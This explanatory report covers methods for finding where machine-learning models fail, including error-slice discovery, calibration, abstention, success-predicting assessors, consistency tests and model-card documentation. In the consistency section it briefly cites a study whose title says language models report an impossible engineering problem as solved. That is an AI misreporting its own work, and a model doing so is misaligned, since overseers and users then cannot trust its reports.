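A tool that selects errors can make a model look weak on a group of inputs even when it does no worse there than elsewhere. Suppose a model has to find the bus in each of 1,000 photographs and misses it in 100. Night scenes make up 200 of the photographs and 20 of the misses. The tool could present those 20 errors as a weakness at night, although the model misses 10% of buses both at night and by day.

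The tool looks for groups of similar images with many errors, and returns 18 of the missed night buses along with two that the model found. A user sees 18 errors in 20 night scenes and concludes that the model fails at night. Although every image in the slice is a night scene, the conclusion is wrong because the tool left out the other 178 night buses that the model found.

To check the idea, the user should choose photographs because they show buses at night, regardless of whether the model got them right. Checking all 200 old night scenes would expose this mistake, but it would not rule out chance. Suppose the data contain 50 groups of 20 photographs, and the model's true error rate is 10% in each. By chance, about two of the groups will contain five or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 25%. A tool that looks for the worst groups will pick those two. On new photographs from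 the same groups, the error rate will probably be near 10%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest building this check into the tools, so that users can test a hypothesis as soon as they form it. They also suggest showing users examples that contradict the hypothesis, since people tend to look for confirmation.

### Newer ways of searching

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reverses the order by starting with possible explanations and then checking them against the data. The method is for models that draw a box around each object in a picture. Such a model may find three bicycles in a street scene and miss a fourth, so marking the whole picture as right or wrong would lose information.

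A language model first suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. It draws some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the pictures. A second model, which takes both images and text, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits the condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. Because it scores correctly detected objects as well as errors, it is less likely to make the mistake about night buses. In one test it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected very distant cars, because their errors showed no consistent trend.

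To evaluate the method, three experienced researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours finding examples of these and of a similar set for another task. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each kind of failure were correct matches, compared with 63% for HiBug2, an earlier method that combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden". The new method also produced only 102 candidate groups, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, too many for a team to read.

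Most of this success came from the language model's general knowledge. Suggestions from that source alone reached 62%, compared with 21% for suggestions from the pictures alone. The method may therefore be better at checking for failures that an expert could have guessed than at finding unexpected ones. The benchmark could not measure whether it finds unexpected failures, because the researchers had replaced the models' answers with the correct ones everywhere outside the failures they had defined.

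The findings can help repair a model. Further training on pictures of bicycles, done in the ordinary way, raised a detector's score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 on a standard measure. Training that gave more weight to bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain slices more reliably. Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so they may name something that played no part in the tested model's prediction. CB-SLICE works on models that first identify the concepts in an image, such as a bird's size and the background, and then use only those concepts to predict an answer. It changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect the answer most, then groups the errors by those concepts.

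On four datasets with known weaknesses, 83% to 100% of the ten most typical images in its matching slices belonged to the right group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. It also found a failure that the researchers had not planted. A model that added two handwritten digits often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it added 3 and 3 to get 5. In a set of bird pictures where the background is a well-known shortcut, because land birds usually appear on land, it found that the background alone did not explain the errors. The bird classifier still recognised about 80% of land birds pictured on water, and some of its mistakes came from misjudging the bird's size.

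The method can name the cause of a failure only if its list of concepts covers that cause, so it cannot name wet windscreens if nobody has listed them. It also forms its slices only from images the model got wrong, so a team still has to measure how often the model is right on similar images.

Another approach starts from a single mistake. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. The model may tend to treat colder cities as further north. To check, a program can find similar cases for a person to label as fitting the pattern or not. The program uses these labels to help choose the next case.

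They tried this on online comments, using the internal representations of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The program usually learned fastest when it requested labels for the comments it classified with the least confidence. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the more than 12,000 available comments were labelled. Accuracy can overstate how well such a program recognises a group if few of the comments belong to it. A simpler version of the program learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from only a few hundred labels, probably because those comments share certain words, but it hardly improved on the "disagree" and "sad" groups with fewer than 1,000. All these groups were defined beforehand, so the experiment tested how few labels a program needs to recognise a group, not whether it can discover a new failure.

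### Searching again after an update

A new version of a model can create blind spots even if it is better on average. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI systems that fix reported software faults. They divided a standard set of these tasks into small slices by how the old version had approached each task and whether it had succeeded. They then changed either the language model or its instructions.

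| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Larger model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The second change of instructions raised the success rate by almost 25 percentage points, yet a fifth of the slices got worse.

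These counts probably overstate the number of real weaknesses. The slices averaged only eight to ten tasks, and one more failure was enough for a slice to count as worse. Muse and colleagues also built the slices so that the old version solved nearly all the tasks in a slice or nearly none. A slice in which the old version had solved every task could only stay the same or get worse, so some decline was likely even without a systematic cause.

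Rerunning every task after each change is expensive. CASPER instead runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version and uses the logs to predict which slices have got worse. Its rankings were modestly better than a random order. With four tasks per slice, its best variants scored about 0.6 on a measure where a random order should score about 0.5 and a perfect one about 0.75. Its slices also reflect how the system behaved rather than what the tasks were about, so a developer would have to study a slice before warning users about a particular kind of task.

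### People as searchers

All these tools search data that a team already has. If the test set contains no wet windscreens, no clustering method will reveal that the model fails on them. Similarly, searching the room classifier's stylish web photographs could not have revealed how well it handles a blurred picture of somebody's kitchen. People can supply these missing inputs.

Developers can ask many users to describe failures in their own words. In 2021 Ángel Cabrera and others proposed crowdsourcing these reports and giving developers a tool to group them and check the patterns. Developers can recruit people to write the reports before a product's release, whereas complaints come afterwards. Unlike a cluster of images, a report often includes a guess at the cause. That guess may be wrong, and the reports, like complaints, cover only failures that people can see.

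A behavioural test suite is a set of small inputs written to check particular abilities. For a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, a tester might write "the food was not bad" to see how it handles negation. Other tests change something that should make no difference, such as the reviewer's name, and check that the output stays the same. The triage experiment that changed only a patient's race was such a test. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and others published CheckList, a framework for writing behavioural tests for language software. In their user study, practitioners who used it found almost three times as many faults as those who did not.

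Test suites are easy to rerun after every update, and they can include a hundred examples of something that occurs once in a million real inputs. But they cover only what their writers thought of, so they are most useful for finding blind spots that a careful person could have predicted. A model can also fail many artificial examples of a kind that real users rarely send.

Testers from an affected group may think of tests that the developers would not. Gender Shades began after software could not detect a researcher's own face. They can also recognise wrong answers that the developers cannot, as with the misidentified celebrities. A clustering tool would not have helped find those errors if the labels were also wrong. But a few testers cannot represent everyone in their group, and the failures they find do not show how common a problem is.

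Few studies have compared people and automated search on the same model. The Apple benchmark allows a limited comparison because experts had defined its failures by hand. The automated method proposed something relevant to 90% of those failures, and 74% of its proposals matched at least one. The other 26% might have been false leads or real failures that the experts had missed, but the benchmark can't be used to tell which.

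The two kinds of search can also work together, with a person noticing a failure and a program finding more cases like it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool for this second step. A practitioner describes a slice of the data where they suspect the model fails, such as "reviews that use sarcasm", and a language model marks the examples in the dataset that fit. The manager who wanted a hundred more examples of a translation error could find them with such a tool, then measure the error rate over all the sentences that fit the description. The language model may mislabel some sentences, so someone who knows the language should check a sample.

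## Predicting failure on inputs that have no known answer

A team needs the correct answers to count a model's errors, but a deployer moving into a new setting often has none. A hospital considering a pneumonia model has thousands of its own X-rays, but nobody has labeled them for testing the model. A company that opens its chatbot to customers in another country can collect their questions, but may employ nobody who can judge the replies.

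A deployer cannot calculate a model's accuracy from new inputs and the model's answers alone. Suppose the model marks 350 of 1,000 new X-rays as pneumonia. All 1,000 answers could be right, or all could be wrong, and the deployer would see the same X-rays and the same answers either way. The second case is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how the new setting resembles the old one.

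A common assumption is that only the mix of cases changes, while accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. The estimate is then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}=\sum_g q_g\,a_g$$

where *q* is a group's share of the new inputs and *a* is the accuracy measured on that group in the old setting. If the model was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 85% of older ones, and 80% of the new hospital's patients are over 65, the estimate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85%, or 87%. The formula gives no estimate at all for a group that was missing from the old data.

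The deployer could assume instead that pneumonia looks the same everywhere but is more common in some places. Suppose the model flagged 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones at the old hospital. If a share *π* of the new patients are ill, it should flag 0.80*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) of them. It flagged 35%, so *π* is 40%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 95%, or 89%. The deployer cannot tell from the X-rays whether 87% or 89% is the better estimate. If the new hospital's scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, both estimates could be far too high.

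### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers an average probability of 88%, about 880 of them should be right, so the deployer could estimate accuracy from the model's output alone. Researchers often measure how far a model falls short of this ideal by its expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

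$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. Suppose one bin has 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 93% of them are right. The other bin has 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.052.

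This calculation also needs correct answers, so the deployer can do it only for the old setting and then has to assume that the calibration carries over to the new one. A model that relies on a shortcut can stay just as confident after the shortcut stops working.

Language models can be poorly calibrated even on ordinary data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 31 tables of data on subjects such as health, finance and transport. The models were given each row as text and predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, without any solved examples. The median calibration error was 0.24 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model from Meta. On many tables the probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low.

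A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers usefully. If it says 60% when it should say 80%, and 70% when it should say 95%, the second answer is still more likely to be right. Ren and colleagues found that predictions closer to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate. When they used this closeness to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUC ranged from about 0.4, slightly worse than guessing, to nearly 0.9. It was highest on the tasks the models were good at, so confidence was least helpful on the tasks they did poorly on, where a deployer would need the warning.

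### Letting the model decline to answer

A deployer can have the model abstain when its confidence is below a chosen threshold and pass those cases to a person. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and passes on the other 200. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it may not do so for everyone.

| Group | Inputs | Errors if it answered everything | Answers given | Errors among those answers |
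|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 60 | 20 (33%) | 45 | 15 (33%) |
| Everyone else | 940 | 80 (8.5%) | 755 | 25 (3.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |

Abstention halves the overall error rate, from 10% to 5%, but does not make the answers the rare group receives any more accurate. The model abstains slightly more often on the rare group (25% of cases, against 20%), so a deployer who checked only abstention rates might think abstention was protecting that group. To discover the problem, someone would have to find the correct answers for the rare group's 45 cases, and even then the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 20% to 47%.

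Real models show the same pattern. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text where models were known to learn shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75% once it answered only half of all cases. On the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.
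- When judging hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more.
- On the other three datasets, accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

One of those three involved fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube, so a model can learn the same shortcut as with collapsed lungs.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold *τ*, the model answers only when the margin *m* is at least *τ* or at most −*τ*, so its accuracy is

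$$\frac{P(m\ge\tau)}{P(m\ge\tau)+P(m\le-\tau)}$$

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on 69% of this group when it answers everything, and on 82% of the cases it still answers at a threshold of 1. For another group, whose curve has the same width but a mean of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% because the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric curves including this one, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

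They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. The worst group would have done better with the hypothetical model. When models were instead trained with group labels to make accuracy similar across groups from the start, abstention improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels, which many datasets lack.

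*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often least certain about under-represented groups, so a model that declines to predict when uncertain can leave decision-makers without a prediction mainly for people in those groups. Whether this harms those people depends on how their cases are then handled. A patient whose scan goes to a good radiologist may be better off than one who gets an automatic answer, while a loan applicant may only wait three weeks longer.

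### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployer can also ignore the model's confidence and check whether a new input resembles the data the model learned from. A common method uses embeddings, as Domino does, and measures how far the new input's embedding *z* lies from the average training embedding *μ*:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The matrix *Σ* describes how much the training data vary in each direction, so a difference adds more to the distance in directions where the training inputs vary little. The team then sets an alarm threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of familiar inputs exceed.

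Individual alarms are often false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily inputs come from a new kind of camera, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 14% of its alarms are correct. The total number of alarms is more informative. If the detector normally flags 5% of inputs but flags 12% of 1,000 one day, the inputs have almost certainly changed, though the team cannot be sure about any single one.

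Such a detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong. A detector could probably have flagged the Indiana X-rays as unfamiliar to every version of the pneumonia model, including the version that classified them about as accurately as images from the hospitals it was trained on.

Models can also make errors on familiar inputs. A pulse oximeter's misleading readings look normal, so no measure of their distance from past readings would flag them.

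A company that builds on a closed language model cannot measure how far its customers' questions are from the model's training data, but it can compare them with its own test cases. It can then at least identify the questions that its test results do not cover.

### Predicting success with a second model

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another model will succeed on a given input. It learns from records of that model's past successes and failures. Many methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty need its internal probabilities. Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in the supplement to their study of assessors that outsiders often cannot get these. An assessor needs only the questions and the results, and it can predict success or failure before the other model runs.

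The difficulty is choosing which features of a question the assessor should use. If it learns that a model fails on questions containing the word "integral", that may help it predict failures on one mathematics test but will help little with legal questions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) describes each question by what it demands of whoever answers it.

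They wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much it contains, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question made up of ten easy sums that must all be right is harder than a single sum, but needs no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

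Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could meet a demand at level 3, and about one in 10,000 at level 5. In a classic psychology puzzle, the solver has to work out where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

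The researchers collected questions from 63 tasks in 20 published tests and had GPT-4o rate each question on every scale. They discarded questions with doubtful answers or unclear wording, and those on which two language models disagreed about whether a reply was correct. This left 16,108 of 21,996 questions, with 289,944 ratings. To check the method, five of the researchers rated 900 examples by hand. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

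They then gave all the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to its success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the usual formula for such a curve:

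$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the ability, *b* is the demand and *a* sets how steep the curve is. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. With *a* set to 1 for illustration, it would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

Average accuracy depends on which questions a test includes, but ability measured this way does not. The Llama model answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The scales also help explain why one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another, which demands far more reasoning. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2,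 4 and 2, facing a question whose corresponding demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

To make the predictions, they trained a separate assessor for each language model. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and used only the 19 numbers describing each question. They scored the assessors by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that an assessor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The averages over the 15 models give more weight to the more accurate models.

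| Questions the assessor had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks in its training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from whole tests it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model the researchers trained to predict success from the questions' full text did about as well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC on new ones was 0.79. It also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, whereas the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed. Predicting from average accuracy alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same probability.

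The most important figure for a deployer in a new setting is 0.75, which means the assessor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to training questions that did not cover every combination of demands, and partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. Those models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the shortage must be worse for current ones. Customers' questions may also differ from test questions more than the tests differ from each other, because the researchers removed any question without a clear correct answer.

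A small calibration error does not rule out large errors on a small group of questions. Overstating the chance of success by 50 percentage points for 2% of the questions would add at most 0.01 to the assessor's calibration error. The scales describe what a question demands, and none of them covers its language or whom it concerns, so two medical questions with identical ratings, one in English and one in Welsh, would get the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others add scales for fairness and safety.

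Success also depends on a model's tendencies, such as how readily it guesses when unsure. Two models with the same knowledge can differ in this, and guessing helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call such tendencies propensities. Their formula multiplies a rising and a falling curve of the kind above, so that success is most likely when the tendency is neither too weak nor too strong. For example, suppose a model that prefers red must choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more money. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red can lead the model to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong one will.

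Researchers studied six families of language models for four tendencies, including taking risks and answering beyond their knowledge, after pushing the models toward or away from each one. Tendencies measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The researchers wrote easy questions so that lack of ability would not hide the tendencies. The effect may be harder to see in ordinary work.

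### Matching abilities to a job

A company usually has to decide whether to use AI for a kind of work rather than for a single question. In their August 2026 report, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to such decisions. They measured six AI systems on a different set of 18 abilities, including memory, planning and social skills. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was for their work.

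The employees did not have to judge any AI system. Prunty and colleagues reason that people know what their own work requires but are poor at predicting how a system unlike themselves will perform. Job requirements also change more slowly than AI models, so when a new model comes out, a company can measure its abilities and compare them with the same requirements.

The systems' performance varied more between abilities than between model families, so choosing the right task may matter more than choosing a different supplier. The jobs relied on much the same core abilities.

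The method weights ability levels by importance, but does not test whether a system is good enough at each ability. Suppose a job weights three abilities at 45%, 45% and 10%, and a system scores 5, 5 and 1 on them. Its weighted average would be 4.6 out of 5, but it would keep failing at a daily step that needs the third ability at level 3. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try out, not to replace the trial.

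They also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people need to check the weaker system only in cases where it is likely to fail.

### Asking the model how well it will do

The simplest method would be to prompt the language model to predict its own performance. Ren and colleagues did this by giving models a description of each of their 31 prediction tasks. They tried three forms of the question, including a request for the expected AUC. The smaller models' predictions were almost unrelated to their actual results. Those of GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, were somewhat better.

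The spread of a model's predicted probabilities was a simpler signal that worked better for all four models and needed no correct answers. The researchers measured it by running each model on the unlabelled rows. A model that gives every patient a 30% risk of diabetes, for example, cannot be separating the ill from the healthy. This spread explained about 60% of the variation in AUC between tasks for GPT-4o, and 27% for the small Llama model.

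The researchers also had the models predict other columns in the same tables, which brought the number of tasks to 316. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 overall, but 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its predictions was at least 0.4. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, so on these tasks it gave most people a probability near 0% or 100%. There were exceptions, because a model can give extreme probabilities and still be wrong.

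Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another, even within the same table. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. A hospital that finds a language model good at predicting which patients have high blood pressure has therefore learned little about whether it can predict which patients will return within a month. This is partly because some outcomes are harder for any method to predict. When the researchers compared each result with that of a conventional model trained on correct answers, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%.

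All four models are now old, and the strongest was the best at forecasting its own results, so current models may do better. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread of predictions to discard unpromising tasks early, but they still recommend testing a model against correct answers before relying on it for anything important.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Repeating a question is another check that needs no answer key. Suppose each question has only one right answer. If a model answers every question twice and the two answers differ for 10% of the questions, at least 5% of its answers must be wrong. Matching answers don't prove that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake both times.

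Models with similar scores on a single run can differ greatly in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes three runs on 25 solvable problems. The uncertainty intervals for the first-run scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in every run, while Sol solved only 16 in all three.

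*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

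Scores inevitably fall somewhat when one wrong answer fails a whole family of questions. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The measured average is much higher, which suggests that the errors cluster on certain questions. Clustered errors are easier to predict. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

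The models could usually succeed. Each of the top five got at least one answer right in every family. A company that tries a question once and gets a good answer therefore knows that the model can do the task, but not that it will do so for every customer.

*HumanSightBench* measures the visual weakness in more detail. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images and kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly. They counted a model as successful on a question if any of its three tries was right, so its score would overstate how reliably it answers. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, 65.6%. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but 27.5% on counting, which was also the highest counting score.

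Neither score measures how often a model would fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, and Su and colleagues removed questions that were already easy for models. The differences between kinds of question are more useful to a deployer. A warehouse that wants a model to count boxes in photographs should expect errors even if it hasn't labelled any photographs yet, and it can start by labelling those with many boxes.

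## Writing the limits down for buyers and users

Teams that find a model's weak spots can write them down for buyers and users, most of whom cannot run the tests needed to find them. The declared boundary is the range of uses and inputs for which the seller says a product works. It may be wider or narrower than the competence boundary, where the error rate passes the tolerance. People may rely on the model where it fails if the declared boundary is too wide, and may lose a useful tool or learn to ignore the warnings if it is too narrow.

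An honest declaration of a model's limits can still leave the buyer with a lot to do. For example, a hospital that follows Epic's advice about patients in their first hour without a blood count needs another way to catch sepsis that starts then.

### Intended use and its engineering counterparts

The most common declaration is a statement of intended use. The EU's AI Act calls this the "intended purpose" and defines it as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. Advertisements count as well as the manual, so a company cannot promise a wide use in its advertisements and a narrow one in its manual. The statement need not include an error rate, and the product may also work well for uses outside it.

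Engineers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from a standard by SAE International, an engineers' association. In a highly automated car, the system itself must respond safely when it reaches the edge of this domain, for example by stopping. The domain must therefore be defined by conditions that the car can detect, not by a general phrase such as "good weather".

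Chemists have the applicability domain. They use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's structure, and the OECD's principles for using these models in regulation ask for a defined domain in which the predictions have a given reliability. One common method computes the leverage of a new substance,

$$h=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

where *x* lists the substance's measured properties, with a 1 in front, and *X* holds the same list for every training substance. By a common rule of thumb, a substance is outside the domain if *h* exceeds 3(*k* + 1)/*n*, for *k* properties and *n* training substances. With 4 properties and 100 substances, the limit is 0.15. This promise comes closest to a competence boundary, because it concerns reliability and anyone can check it for a single substance. But like other measures of unfamiliarity, leverage can miss substances that look ordinary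 and behave strangely.

A general-purpose chatbot fits none of these well, because its makers intend it for almost anything and nobody has a short list of measurements that covers every question a customer might ask.

### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and others proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document, with nine sections, to accompany a trained model. The entries in the last column are for an invented model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

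| Section | What belongs there | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, version, date, type of model | Version 2.1, March 2026, image classifier |
| Intended use | Uses, users, and uses to avoid | Puts adult X-rays in order for a radiologist; not for children |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and settings that may affect results | Age, sex, fixed or portable X-ray machine |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Sensitivity at a score of 0.4 |
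| Evaluation data | Source of the test cases | 6,000 X-rays from three hospitals not used in training |
| Training data | Source and make-up of the examples | 90,000 X-rays from two hospitals, 4% from portable machines |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations | Sensitivity 91% on fixed machines, 74% on portable ones (210 ill patients) |
| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and sensitive data | A missed case may delay treatment |
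| Caveats and recommendations | Untested conditions and advice | No tests on patients under 18; read portable X-rays without waiting for a score |

A hospital can act on the entry about portable machines because it names the condition, the size of the failure and the number of patients. With the number of patients, a reader can work out that the true figure probably lies between 68% and 80%.

Compare a sentence from a real card, for a model built on Google's older language model BERT: "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model." A reader cannot tell which biases these are or whom they affect, and would do nothing differently after reading it. The example comes from an audit by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*

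A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and others designed it as a list of questions for whoever created the data, in seven sections:

- The motivation section explains why the dataset exists.
- Composition covers what it contains, what is missing, and how demographic groups are distributed in it.
- Collection covers who gathered the data, how, and whether the people in it consented.
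- Processing covers cleaning and labelling.
- The sections on use, distribution and maintenance cover what the data are suitable for, who may have them and who will correct them.

A datasheet could show that only 4% of the X-rays came from portable machines, but not how well a model performs on those X-rays.

### From the test to the user

A written limit protects people only if someone knows the limit, records it and passes it on, and the user then reads it, understands it and acts on it. If each of these six steps happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would happen for about 26% of limits (0.8⁶).

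Developers often do not record limits at all. Liang and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

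Many of the limitations sections said little about the model's limits. Only 30.1% of them discussed limits of the data, or about 5% of all cards. In the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. The evaluation sections mostly gave one figure for the whole test set, so readers could not tell from them whether the model performed worse for a particular group. A keyword search may miss limits described in unusual words, and many models on the site are probably experiments not meant for sale.

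*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes the model cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models in October 2023 as mostly incomplete, and some as barely altered copies of other cards. A copied card that describes a different model's weaknesses is worse than no card.

More recent cards mention bias more often. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (*AI Transparency Atlas*, 2025) looked at 100 cards from the same site and found that about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though few in any depth. The difference from 2022 may be partly due to which cards they chose. Readers would also have trouble finding the information, because the cards put usage instructions and advice under 97 different headings.

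Records of the data have similar weaknesses, even when people are asked to write them. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to describe a dataset they had worked with by answering the datasheet questions. The participants thought documentation was useful, especially for helping colleagues find data. But they concentrated on whether a dataset was approved for use and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. They did not connect the questions with fairness or harm, although the questions were designed largely to address those issues. When they did not know an answer, they usually did not ask anyone who might. They also struggled to imagine what someone unfamiliar with the data would need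 to know, which makes it hard to write for a buyer.

### What the makers of general-purpose models disclose

A company that builds on someone else's model depends on the information the model's maker passes on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model makers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

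The fall is partly due to a harder test, because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions and added new companies. But some of it is real, since companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Two of the questions cover the mix of languages and subject areas in the data, which a buyer would need to make even a rough guess at a model's weak domains. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a good score comes from questions that were in the training data.

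Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to the public, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. The index does not prove this explanation, but it suggests that buyers have some power to obtain the information.

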